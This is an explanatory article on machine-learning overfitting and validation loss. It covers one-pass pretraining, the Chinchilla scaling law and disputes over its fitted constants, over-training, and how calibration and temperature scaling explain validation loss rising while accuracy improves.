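# Overfitting, validation loss and training at scale

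## What do training loss and validation loss measure, and when is a model overfitted?

A statistical or machine-learning model is overfitted when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same kind. To detect overfitting, developers usually keep some data out of training and measure the model's error on it during training. This error is called the validation loss, and the error on the training examples is called the training loss.

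A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. At each training step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. One full pass over the training data is an epoch. The program periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and developers can later return to any checkpoint they kept.

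Developers first pretrain a chat assistant on enormous amounts of general text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on smaller and more specific datasets, such as instructions paired with good responses. A model can overfit a small dataset that it trains on many times far more easily than a huge one that it trains on once.

### Three sets of data

Low training loss is weak evidence that a model is good. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains why by comparing a model that always predicts the same constant with a straight-line model, which can become that constant if its slope is zero. The straight line's training loss can never be higher than the constant's. It will almost always be lower, even when the data are pure random noise, because some small slope will fit the noise slightly better. The more flexible model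 therefore gets a lower training loss whether or not it has found a real pattern.

Developers split their data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters to the training set. They use the validation set, also called the development set, to make choices about the model, such as how big to make it, when to stop training, and which of several versions to keep. After making those choices, they use the test set once or a very few times to estimate how well the finished model will do on new data.

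### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

For language models the loss is almost always cross-entropy. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all N tokens:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

The unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

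| Probability given to the correct token | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 19.9 |

A token that the model predicted with complete certainty adds nothing to the loss, but the loss on a single token has no upper limit, so a handful of tokens to which the model gave almost no probability can raise the average for a whole validation set. The loss on ordinary text cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict every next word. A loss of 2.3 means little unless it is compared with another model's loss on the same text.

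Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy in nats, so it expresses the same quantity on a different scale. Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or 1.50 nats, and the perplexity is about 4.5. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it had to pick among four or five equally likely tokens each time. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare three very simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million more. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used one previous word had 170, and the one that used two had 109. The corresponding cross-entropies are 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats.

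Both measures are averages per token, which causes trouble when two models cut text into tokens differently. A model with long tokens makes fewer and harder guesses, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Bits per byte gets round this by dividing by the length of the text. The formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026) is

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × cross-entropy in nats / ln 2

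In the two-token example, the total loss is 4.32 bits. If the two tokens make up ten bytes of text, the loss is 0.43 bits per byte.

Bits per byte is not quite neutral between tokenizers (the programs that cut up the text), though many researchers treat it as neutral and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it that way. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should give them all the same score. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and got worse on either side. A larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. Comparing models with different tokenizers therefore favors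 one of them. The tokenizer stays the same within a single training run, so loss per token is good enough for tracking one model over time.

### The textbook curve

In the usual diagram of overfitting, training loss falls throughout, while validation loss falls to a minimum and then rises. The model first learns patterns that also hold for new data, and later increasingly fits accidental features of its training examples.

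Jurafsky and Martin give an example of such accidents that doesn't involve a neural network. Their model picks each word by looking up which words followed the previous three in Shakespeare's works, and it produced the line "It cannot be but so", which comes straight from *King John*. Shakespeare's works contain only 884,647 words, and "It cannot be" has just six continuations in them, counting the full stop. Such a model fits Shakespeare better as its context gets longer. But in its plain form it gives zero probability to any sequence it has not seen, so a single new sequence in fresh text makes its loss on that text infinite.

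Early stopping is the standard remedy for overfitting. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the basic recipe: train on the training set only, check the validation error every few epochs, stop as soon as it is higher than at the last check, and keep the parameters from that earlier check. This recipe is too simple because validation error can rise and then fall again. In a real run with a small network, it went through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400, and the lowest point came at epoch 205. The basic recipe would have stopped at the first rise. Still, continuing to epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after an early dip at epoch 45 lowered the validation error by only 1.1% and took about seven times as long. Over 1,296 runs, rules that waited longer before stopping gave about 4% better results on new data, on average, but took about four times as long to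 train.

Those networks were tiny and had at most a few thousand examples each, so the percentages probably don't carry over to language models, but the practical advice does. Hugging Face's *Understanding Learning Curves*, a lesson for people who fine-tune language models, uses a setting called patience to stop training only after validation loss has failed to improve three times in a row, and then reloads the best checkpoint. The largest pretraining runs seldom reach a minimum in validation loss, and their developers compare the loss with the prediction of a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs.

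The same pattern appears when developers vary the size of the model instead of the length of training. The Edinburgh notes fit increasingly complex polynomial curves to a few points, and training error falls as complexity increases. The quadratic is too simple, the ninth-order curve bends wildly to reach the points, and the fifth-order curve has the lowest validation error. The fourth to seventh orders all do about equally well, and the notes suggest that a person choosing by hand might pick the fourth because it is simpler.

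### Three things called overfitting

People use "overfitting" for at least three different observations, and many arguments about overfitting in large models depend on which one the speaker means.

One definition of overfitting is a positive generalization gap, meaning that validation loss is higher than training loss. *What is overfitting?* (2021) describes a large difference between training and test error as the concept of overfitting that people most readily agree on, and leaves the modeler to decide how large is too large. The Edinburgh notes describe people who rejected the model with the best validation error because its gap was bigger, and call that decision "misguided". This objection seems right for anyone who has to choose a model. Suppose model A has a training loss of 2.0 and a validation loss of 2.4, while model B has 2.5 and 2.6. A's gap is four times as wide, but A still predicts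 new text better. A wide gap is more useful as a hint about what to try next, such as more data or a method that constrains the parameters.

A model can also be called overfitted when its validation loss has passed its minimum and is rising. A later checkpoint then predicts held-out data worse than an earlier one, although it fits the training data better. This criterion comes closest to the plain meaning of the word. It also avoids a weakness in a well-known definition by Tom Mitchell, which the Edinburgh notes quote from a 1997 textbook. By that definition, a model overfits if some alternative has higher training error but lower error on new data. The notes point out that almost any model ever fitted would qualify, since such an alternative nearly always exists. If the alternatives are limited to earlier checkpoints of the same run, a developer can check whether the model meets the definition.

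A model can also be called overfitted when it gets worse at the tasks people care about, such as answering questions or writing working code. Loss is an average over every token, while a task score may depend on only a few of them, so loss can get worse while the score does not. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, trained small image classifiers whose validation loss rose while their accuracy held steady or improved. In language models, Jurafsky and Martin note that lower perplexity usually goes with better task results but does not guarantee them. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a much weaker link across 85 models that differed in their tokenizer, with a correlation between bits per byte and score of −0.30 on a set of school mathematics problems and about zero on a grammar test. Changing the tokenizer is an unusual way for models to differ,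 though, so this result is little evidence about two checkpoints of one run.

A model can have a wide gap between training and validation loss, and a validation loss well past its minimum, while getting the best task scores of its training run. Whether such a model is overfitted depends on the definition of overfitting.

### How exact is a validation loss?

A validation loss is an average over a finite sample, so another sample would have given a slightly different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of their number. According to the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars*, the measured average should fall within one standard error of the true average about two thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time.

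The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many documents. If the loss varies from document to document with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 documents and 0.005 with 10,000. *Byte Language Models* uses a validation set that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 used in training it, with 18,523 documents from sources that include web pages, books, code and Wikipedia. At the same spread, its standard error would be just under 0.004. Losses of 2.31 and 2.30 on two such samples would differ by about two standard errors of the difference, which is borderline. Task scores are often much less precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that gets half of 164 questions right.

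The formula assumes that the items are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. They share a topic and an author, so if the model predicts one badly, it will probably predict its neighbors badly too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on tests where several questions concern the same passage. On one reading test, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 after accounting for the grouping. For the same reason, using the number of tokens instead of documents as the sample size would understate the standard error of a validation loss.

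Comparing two models' losses is easier than measuring either one precisely, provided that both models are evaluated on the same validation text. In an extreme example from the Edinburgh notes, model A's loss is 0.1 lower than model B's on every one of 1,000 test cases. A is clearly better, even if the standard error of each model's average loss is 0.5, because the uncertainty in the comparison depends on how much the difference varies from case to case. Two checkpoints of one run usually have high loss on the same documents, so a developer can detect a rise of 0.01 between them with far less data than it takes to measure either loss to within 0.01. This calculation applies only to the particular trained models, and it leaves out the noise from training, since training again from a different random start would give somewhat different models.

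### What the method assumes

The error bars cover only the uncertainty from random sampling. They do not account for using the wrong validation data, and the method relies on two assumptions about those data.

The validation data must resemble the data the model will be used on. Jurafsky and Martin write that a model for transcribing chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures, and a general-purpose model on a wide variety of texts. The Edinburgh notes call the assumption that future examples come from the same distribution "usually wrong", because the world changes. Developers commonly draw the validation set at random from the same collection as the training set, which makes the two sets similar but doesn't make either resemble the questions users will ask.

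The validation data must also have played no part in building the model. The most obvious violation is contamination, where validation text ends up in the training set and the model gives it a higher probability than it would give to new text. Using validation loss to choose between models is a subtler violation. If a developer tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, the choice depends partly on luck, and that loss probably slightly underestimates the loss on new text. Early stopping has the same bias because it keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Developers therefore hold back a separate test set for the final measurement, though using it repeatedly introduces the same bias.

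## Why do the largest training runs seldom show overfitting?

The largest pretraining runs go through most of their text only once. Memorizing a page's accidental features doesn't help a model that will never train on that page again, and each new page works as a small validation set. Training loss and validation loss therefore stay close together, and both usually keep falling until the developer ends the run.

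### The one-pass argument

Take training step 1,001. The parameters at that point depend only on the first 1,000 batches. Batch 1,001 is a new random sample of text, so it had no influence on them. The training program computes the model's loss on this batch, and only then uses the result to update the parameters. That loss is a measurement on text the model hasn't trained on, which is what a validation loss is. If θ stands for the current parameters and z for a random piece of new text, then

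average over all z of loss(θ, z) = loss of θ on new data

The loss on one batch of unseen text can be higher or lower than the test loss by chance, but it is an unbiased estimate, meaning it has no tendency in either direction. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) relied on this to use training loss as an estimate of test loss when fitting a scaling law, on the condition that a run uses fewer tokens than the corpus contains.

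Chance differences between batches have little effect on the average loss, because batches are big. The batches for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their scaling law, started at 1.5 million tokens. If a document has about 1,000 tokens and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents, the standard error for one such batch is about 0.013 nats. Averaging over ten batches reduces this to about 0.004 nats. That average includes losses from slightly earlier and worse parameters, but late in a run this makes almost no difference.

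*Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) showed that the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) from a new example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the error on all new data. One-pass training therefore directly optimizes the error on new data. Repeated training on a fixed dataset optimizes the error on that dataset, which may not reduce the error on new data.

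*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares training on repeated data with training on new data. One network trained on 50,000 examples for 100 epochs, and another trained on 5 million examples once, so both processed the same number of examples. The network with repeated data had a large generalization gap, but its test error stayed close to that of the one-pass network. In that experiment, test error depended much more on how fast a network learned from new data than on the gap.

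The validation loss can still jump if the learning rate (the size of each update) is too high, but the training loss jumps too, so developers can detect the problem without a separate validation set. The argument also applies only to the loss measured on each batch before the model updates on it. At the end of a run, the loss on old batches would probably be somewhat lower than on new text, because the model has trained on them.

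The argument holds only if every batch is new. Web corpora contain many copies of the same pages, and a model gives a second copy a higher probability than it would give a new page, so training loss drops below the loss on new text. Deliberate repetition, which is now common, has the same effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes current pipelines that filter raw text aggressively and then upsample the best subsets, meaning they include those documents more often. A run on such data can go through most of its corpus once and the part its developers value most several times.

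The batches must also come from the same distribution throughout. If a developer saves the code in the training data for the end of the run, the training loss will change when the run reaches it, even if the model's predictions are no better or worse. This is one good reason to keep a validation set in a one-pass run. The validation text is the same at every checkpoint, so any change in its loss must come from the model.

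### The Chinchilla law

Because the loss in a one-pass run usually has no minimum, developers judge it against a scaling law.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models' loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when models get bigger or train on more text. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

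Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla answered 67.6% of MMLU's exam-style questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan partly to Kaplan's use of the same learning rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work suggesting that the disagreement also came from how researchers counted parameters and compute, and how well they tuned their models.

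The law from the 2022 paper is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the final loss. Researchers fit the five constants to experimental runs.

- E is the floor, the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset are.
- A/N^α is the cost of the model's limited size. It is the difference between the best possible predictor and the best predictor that a model with N parameters could be.
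- B/D^β is the cost of limited training. One pass over D tokens leaves a model short of the best it could be at its size. This is a cost of too little training, so it is close to the opposite of overfitting.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the update takes about four more operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within 10%.

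A fixed C forces a choice, because a bigger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

A run is compute-optimal when a little more compute would lower the loss equally whether it went into model size or data. If α and β, the scaling-law exponents for model size and data, are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

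### A worked example and a disputed set of constants

A model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and training it takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20, operations. Hoffmann and colleagues list almost the same figures, 20.2 billion tokens and 1.21 × 10^20 operations.

Predicting the loss requires the five constants, and researchers have disputed these. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the law again. They got noticeably different constants:

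| Source | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

For the example model, the two sets of constants give these predictions in nats per token:

| Constants | Size term | Data term, 20 billion tokens | Loss, 20 billion tokens | Loss, 40 billion tokens |
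|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 | 2.445 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 2.450 |

Doubling the data lowers the predicted loss by 0.08 or 0.09 nats. The two fits give almost the same total loss even though B differs by a factor of five, because the refit's higher floor offsets its faster-shrinking data term. Good predictions in the region of the experiments are therefore weak evidence that the individual constants are right.

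The two fits differ more when used to plan a large run. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that, at Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while theirs imply about 20. Chinchilla used 20, in line with two other methods in the 2022 Chinchilla paper that don't rely on the formula.

The 2022 team has since confirmed that the cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up and so stopped before it reached the best fit. The same fault produced implausibly narrow uncertainty ranges. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that ranges that narrow would have needed about 600,000 runs. The rounded constants in the body of the paper, such as 0.28 for β, also raise the predicted loss in the example from 2.53 to 2.58, an error more than half as large as the gain from doubling the data.

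In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found that the parameter counts in the 2022 Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from the counts implied by the models' described dimensions. They refitted the scaling law with three different versions of the counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time. A constant error added to every model's count would matter more, because it could make the best ratio change as compute grows.

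### From small runs to large ones

To fit such a law, researchers train many small models with different values of N and D, record the final losses, and use a program to find the constants that make the formula match those losses most closely. They can then predict the loss of a run they haven't done yet from its N and D. Most of the compute in the 2022 experiments went to runs of up to 3 × 10^21 operations, and the target, Gopher's budget, was nearly 200 times larger.

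This kind of extrapolation has worked well in several settings. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, predicted the validation loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens from experiments that took 300 times less compute. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the method to models for particle physics, where a law fitted to small runs predicted the loss of five larger models with an average error of 0.26% and a worst error of 0.66%.

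The Chinchilla formula is less accurate far from the runs it was fitted to. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, tested it on two large collections of runs. Within the range of model sizes and token counts used for the fit, the average error was about 0.8%. For runs beyond that range in both size and data, it was 2.5% in one collection and 5.2% in the other. On a loss of 2.53, those two errors are 0.06 and 0.13 nats, while doubling the data in the example lowered the loss by only 0.08.

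The proposed explanation is that the formula adds the size term and the data term, which makes the benefit of more data the same for a small model as for a large one. In the measurements behind this explanation, increasing both together helped more than the sum implies. Applying one extra exponent to the two terms jointly cut one error from 5.2% to 0.7%, but another only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the new version was no better than the old formula, so the case for replacing the formula depends on which measurements are used.

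Developers of the largest models often avoid the problem. According to Videau and colleagues, these developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fit a simple curve of loss against compute at that ratio. When Videau and colleagues tested this approach, the average error was about 1%, and 0.8% for ratios between 10 and 40.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that a curve fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters is reliable only at that ratio. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, the parameter count N and the token count D always rise together. When α and β are nearly equal, the size term and the data term then shrink at almost the same rate, so the fit can determine their sum but not how much each contributes. Many different values of A and B fit equally well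 but give different predictions for 100 tokens per parameter. In experiments on models with 5 to 77 million parameters, designs with well-spread ratios predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published designs the team checked, 13 failed its test for enough variety, though most of these failed by a modest margin and still gave usable fits.

Scaling laws are hard to fit using very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for one in models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they saw no law. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Even then, independent fits that agreed near the data gave very different values for the loss floor E, which matters more the further one extrapolates. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear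 Frontier*, corrected for a related problem, that real loss curves bend away from a single power law. On the Chinchilla runs, an estimate from small pilot runs had model size growing with compute to the power 0.67, which is too fast. Their corrections lowered the exponent to between 0.53 and 0.56, much closer to the 0.50 in the 2022 Chinchilla paper.

Within these limits, checking a one-pass run against the predicted loss curve is more useful than checking it for overfitting. Suppose the example model finishes its 20 billion tokens at a loss of 2.60 instead of the predicted 2.53. Training and validation loss would both be 2.60 and still falling, so the textbook test would show no overfitting. Yet by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a healthy run would have reached 2.60 after only about 12 billion tokens. Something, perhaps a badly chosen learning rate or a software bug, has wasted about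 40% of the data. The gap of 0.07 is nearly 3% of the loss, so a developer whose curve is accurate to 1% would notice it, but someone extrapolating a long way with the plain Chinchilla formula might not.

The constants in the example are specific to one corpus and one tokenizer. Videau and colleagues got a floor of 0.45 on one of their collections and 1.75 on the other with the same formula, so developers have to fit their own curve.

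### Why developers train past the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Each token the model processes costs more when the model has more parameters. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal amount, which Gadre and colleagues call over-training. Even a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on at least 37 tokens per parameter.

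Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling-law constants predict a loss of 2.530 for the example model, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. A model half that size would need about 48 billion tokens, or 96 per parameter, to reach the same loss. Training it would take about 20% more compute, but using it would take half as much compute per token. At about two operations per parameter per token, the compute saved in use would equal the extra training compute after roughly 24 billion tokens, which a popular product would presumably process quickly.

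Even smaller models would need more data and compute to reach the same loss. A quarter-size model would need about 290 billion tokens and 3.6 times the original compute. Below about 140 million parameters, the formula's size term alone would keep the loss above 2.53 however much text the model trained on. These last figures are rough because the formula is least accurate when model size and data are most out of balance.

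Overtraining means training a model on more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, which is different from overfitting. As long as the extra tokens are new, the one-pass argument still holds, and the smaller model's loss on new text keeps falling from 20 tokens per parameter to 96. The developer uses more training compute than that loss requires, but gets a model that is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models far above 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained for this reason, and stresses that the ratio is optimal only for a fixed training budget.

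Overtraining uses up text faster, which can make overfitting possible. Gadre and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating tokens, which limited their 1.4-billion-parameter model to 80 tokens per parameter on C4, a web corpus of 138 billion tokens. On a corpus of 1.15 trillion tokens, they could go to 640.

### What the law leaves out

The Chinchilla law cannot predict overfitting because its predicted loss always falls as data is added. Its slope with respect to data is −βB/D^(β+1), which is negative for every D, so even the hundredth copy of the same page lowers the predicted loss. The same is true of the version with the extra exponent. This is harmless while the tokens are new, but it makes the prediction wrong when they repeat. Lovelace and colleagues trained models for up to 16 epochs on small datasets and found that the Chinchilla formula increasingly underestimated the loss as repetitions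 grew, which is why they and others have built separate laws for repeated data.

The scaling law also doesn't measure the quality of the corpus. D counts tokens, so a token of spam adds as much to it as a token from a textbook. The loss floor E depends on how predictable the text is, not how useful it is. A corpus full of cookie notices and navigation menus would be easy to predict, so a model could reach a low loss on it, exactly as a well-fitted curve predicts, and learn very little. Training for a single pass doesn't prevent this, because each new batch is an unbiased sample of the same bad text.

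Comparing losses is safer when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues use pretraining loss as a stand-in for a model's abilities only under that condition, and they warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the text is of high quality. They were also cautious about Chinchilla's language-modeling scores, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on some of the test passages.

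## How can validation loss rise while a model improves?

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is the right one. Every error lowers accuracy by the same amount, but an error adds far more to cross-entropy if the model was nearly certain of its wrong answer. Validation loss can therefore rise while accuracy improves, if the model gets more answers right but becomes much more confident in the ones it still gets wrong.

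### A worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with two options, at two checkpoints of the same run.

| Checkpoint | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 7, with 0.7 on the truth | 3, with 0.3 on the truth | 70% | 0.61 |
| Late | 8, with 0.99 on the truth | 2, with 0.01 on the truth | 80% | 0.93 |

The early loss is (7 × 0.357 + 3 × 1.204)/10, and the late loss is (8 × 0.010 + 2 × 4.605)/10. The two remaining errors make up 99% of the late loss. The loss on each rose from 1.2 nats to 4.6, which outweighs the improvement on the other eight questions.

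If the late model had given each of its answers a probability of 0.8, it would still have got eight right, but its loss would have been only 0.50. With the same eight right, its loss would exceed the early model's once its confidence rose above about 0.94.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Test loss fell sharply when they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, then began to rise. While it rose, test error fell from 29% to 27%.

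Venter and colleagues, whose small image classifiers showed the same mismatch, looked at the loss on each validation image separately. The loss kept falling on the vast majority of images but climbed to extreme values on a small minority. Most images were never outliers, and the images with the highest losses at the end of training had been outliers for most of the run, so the same few images caused the rise throughout.

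### Why confidence keeps growing

A simple two-class classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. The sign of the score determines its answer, and 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability it gives to the positive class. Suppose the weights already classify every training example correctly. Doubling all the weights leaves the answers unchanged but doubles every score, which moves the probability of each correct answer closer to 1. If a positive example's score rises from 2 to 4, its loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02. Training loss can always fall further in this way, so training keeps enlarging the weights.

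At the same time, the loss on a misclassified validation example rises, from 2.13 at a score of 2 in the wrong direction to 4.02 at a score of 4.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens. They assumed that the classifier is linear and that some set of weights gets every training example right. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

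w(t) = ŵ × ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the direction of the max-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Three things follow:

- The training loss falls roughly as 1/t.
- The loss on any validation example that the max-margin boundary misclassifies grows in proportion to ln t, so a single such example is enough to make validation loss rise eventually.
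- The direction of the weights gets closer to the max-margin direction, but the distance shrinks only as 1/ln t. Accuracy on new data can therefore go on improving slowly, long after the training error has reached zero.

To see whether a deep network behaves similarly, Soudry and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, for 4,000 epochs:

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
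|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled, but by the end the network made over a quarter fewer errors. Early stopping on validation loss would have kept one of the worst checkpoints in the table.

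The proof covers linear models and a few special cases of deep networks, such as training a single layer after the rest has settled. It also depends on the training method. In a small test with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and is commonly used for language models, the weights settled on a different boundary. Whatever the method, larger scores lower the loss on examples the model already gets right.

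The theory also requires training data that the model can fit completely. A language model can come close to this on a small dataset that it trains on many times, because a long passage rarely appears twice with different continuations, but it can't do so on trillions of tokens in a single pass. This is consistent with the evidence that models pretrained in one pass usually assign fairly accurate probabilities, and that they often lose this accuracy in fine-tuning.

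Weight decay counteracts the growth by pulling the weights toward zero. Guo and colleagues found that a network's confidence matched its accuracy less closely when they used less weight decay. The match kept improving as they increased weight decay past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will probably get an overconfident model.

### Two parts of the loss

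A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers correctly.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a decomposition of cross-entropy that separates the two:

loss = calibration part + ranking part

The ranking part, which they call refinement error, is the loss that would remain if each of the model's probabilities were replaced with the best possible value, knowing only the model's output. The calibration part is the loss this replacement would remove. In the worked example, the late model always has 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so the best replacement for 0.99 is 0.8. The early model has 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so its 0.7 needs no correction.

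| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration part | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Ranking part | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Total loss | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The late model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the whole rise in loss comes from worse calibration. Berta and colleagues measured the ranking and calibration parts of the loss while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that they reached their minimums at different epochs. Total loss was lowest at an epoch where neither part was at its minimum, and the ranking part kept falling after that.

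### Temperature scaling

In practice nobody knows the best replacement for each probability, so developers use a rough substitute called temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, before the conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data, without changing the network's parameters.

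Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. In the worked example, the late model's chosen answer has a logit 4.6 higher than the other answer's. Dividing by a T of about 3.3 reduces the difference to 1.39, which gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.8 and lowers the loss from 0.93 to 0.50.

To find out why validation loss is rising, a developer can fit the temperature T at each checkpoint and compare the loss before and after scaling. If the plain loss rises while the scaled loss keeps falling, the model is becoming overconfident but its ranking of answers is still improving. If both rise, the ranking has probably got worse, and changing the temperature won't fix it. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) tracked the best T during training on images with many wrong labels and found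 that it increased with the number of epochs, as expected if the models were growing more overconfident.

A single temperature T can only correct confidence that is too high or too low on all predictions. If a language model is overconfident about names but well calibrated on grammar, T will leave some calibration error in place, which will show up in the test as worse ranking. A more flexible correction would remove more of the error but could overfit the validation set. A rise in the scaled loss is therefore weaker evidence than a fall.

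Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest scaled loss, then calibrating it. In tests with two image networks on three datasets, with ten training runs on each, this generally gave a lower test loss than choosing the checkpoint by unscaled validation loss and then scaling. It also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets in a collection of 196 tabular datasets, though results were noisier on small or easy ones.

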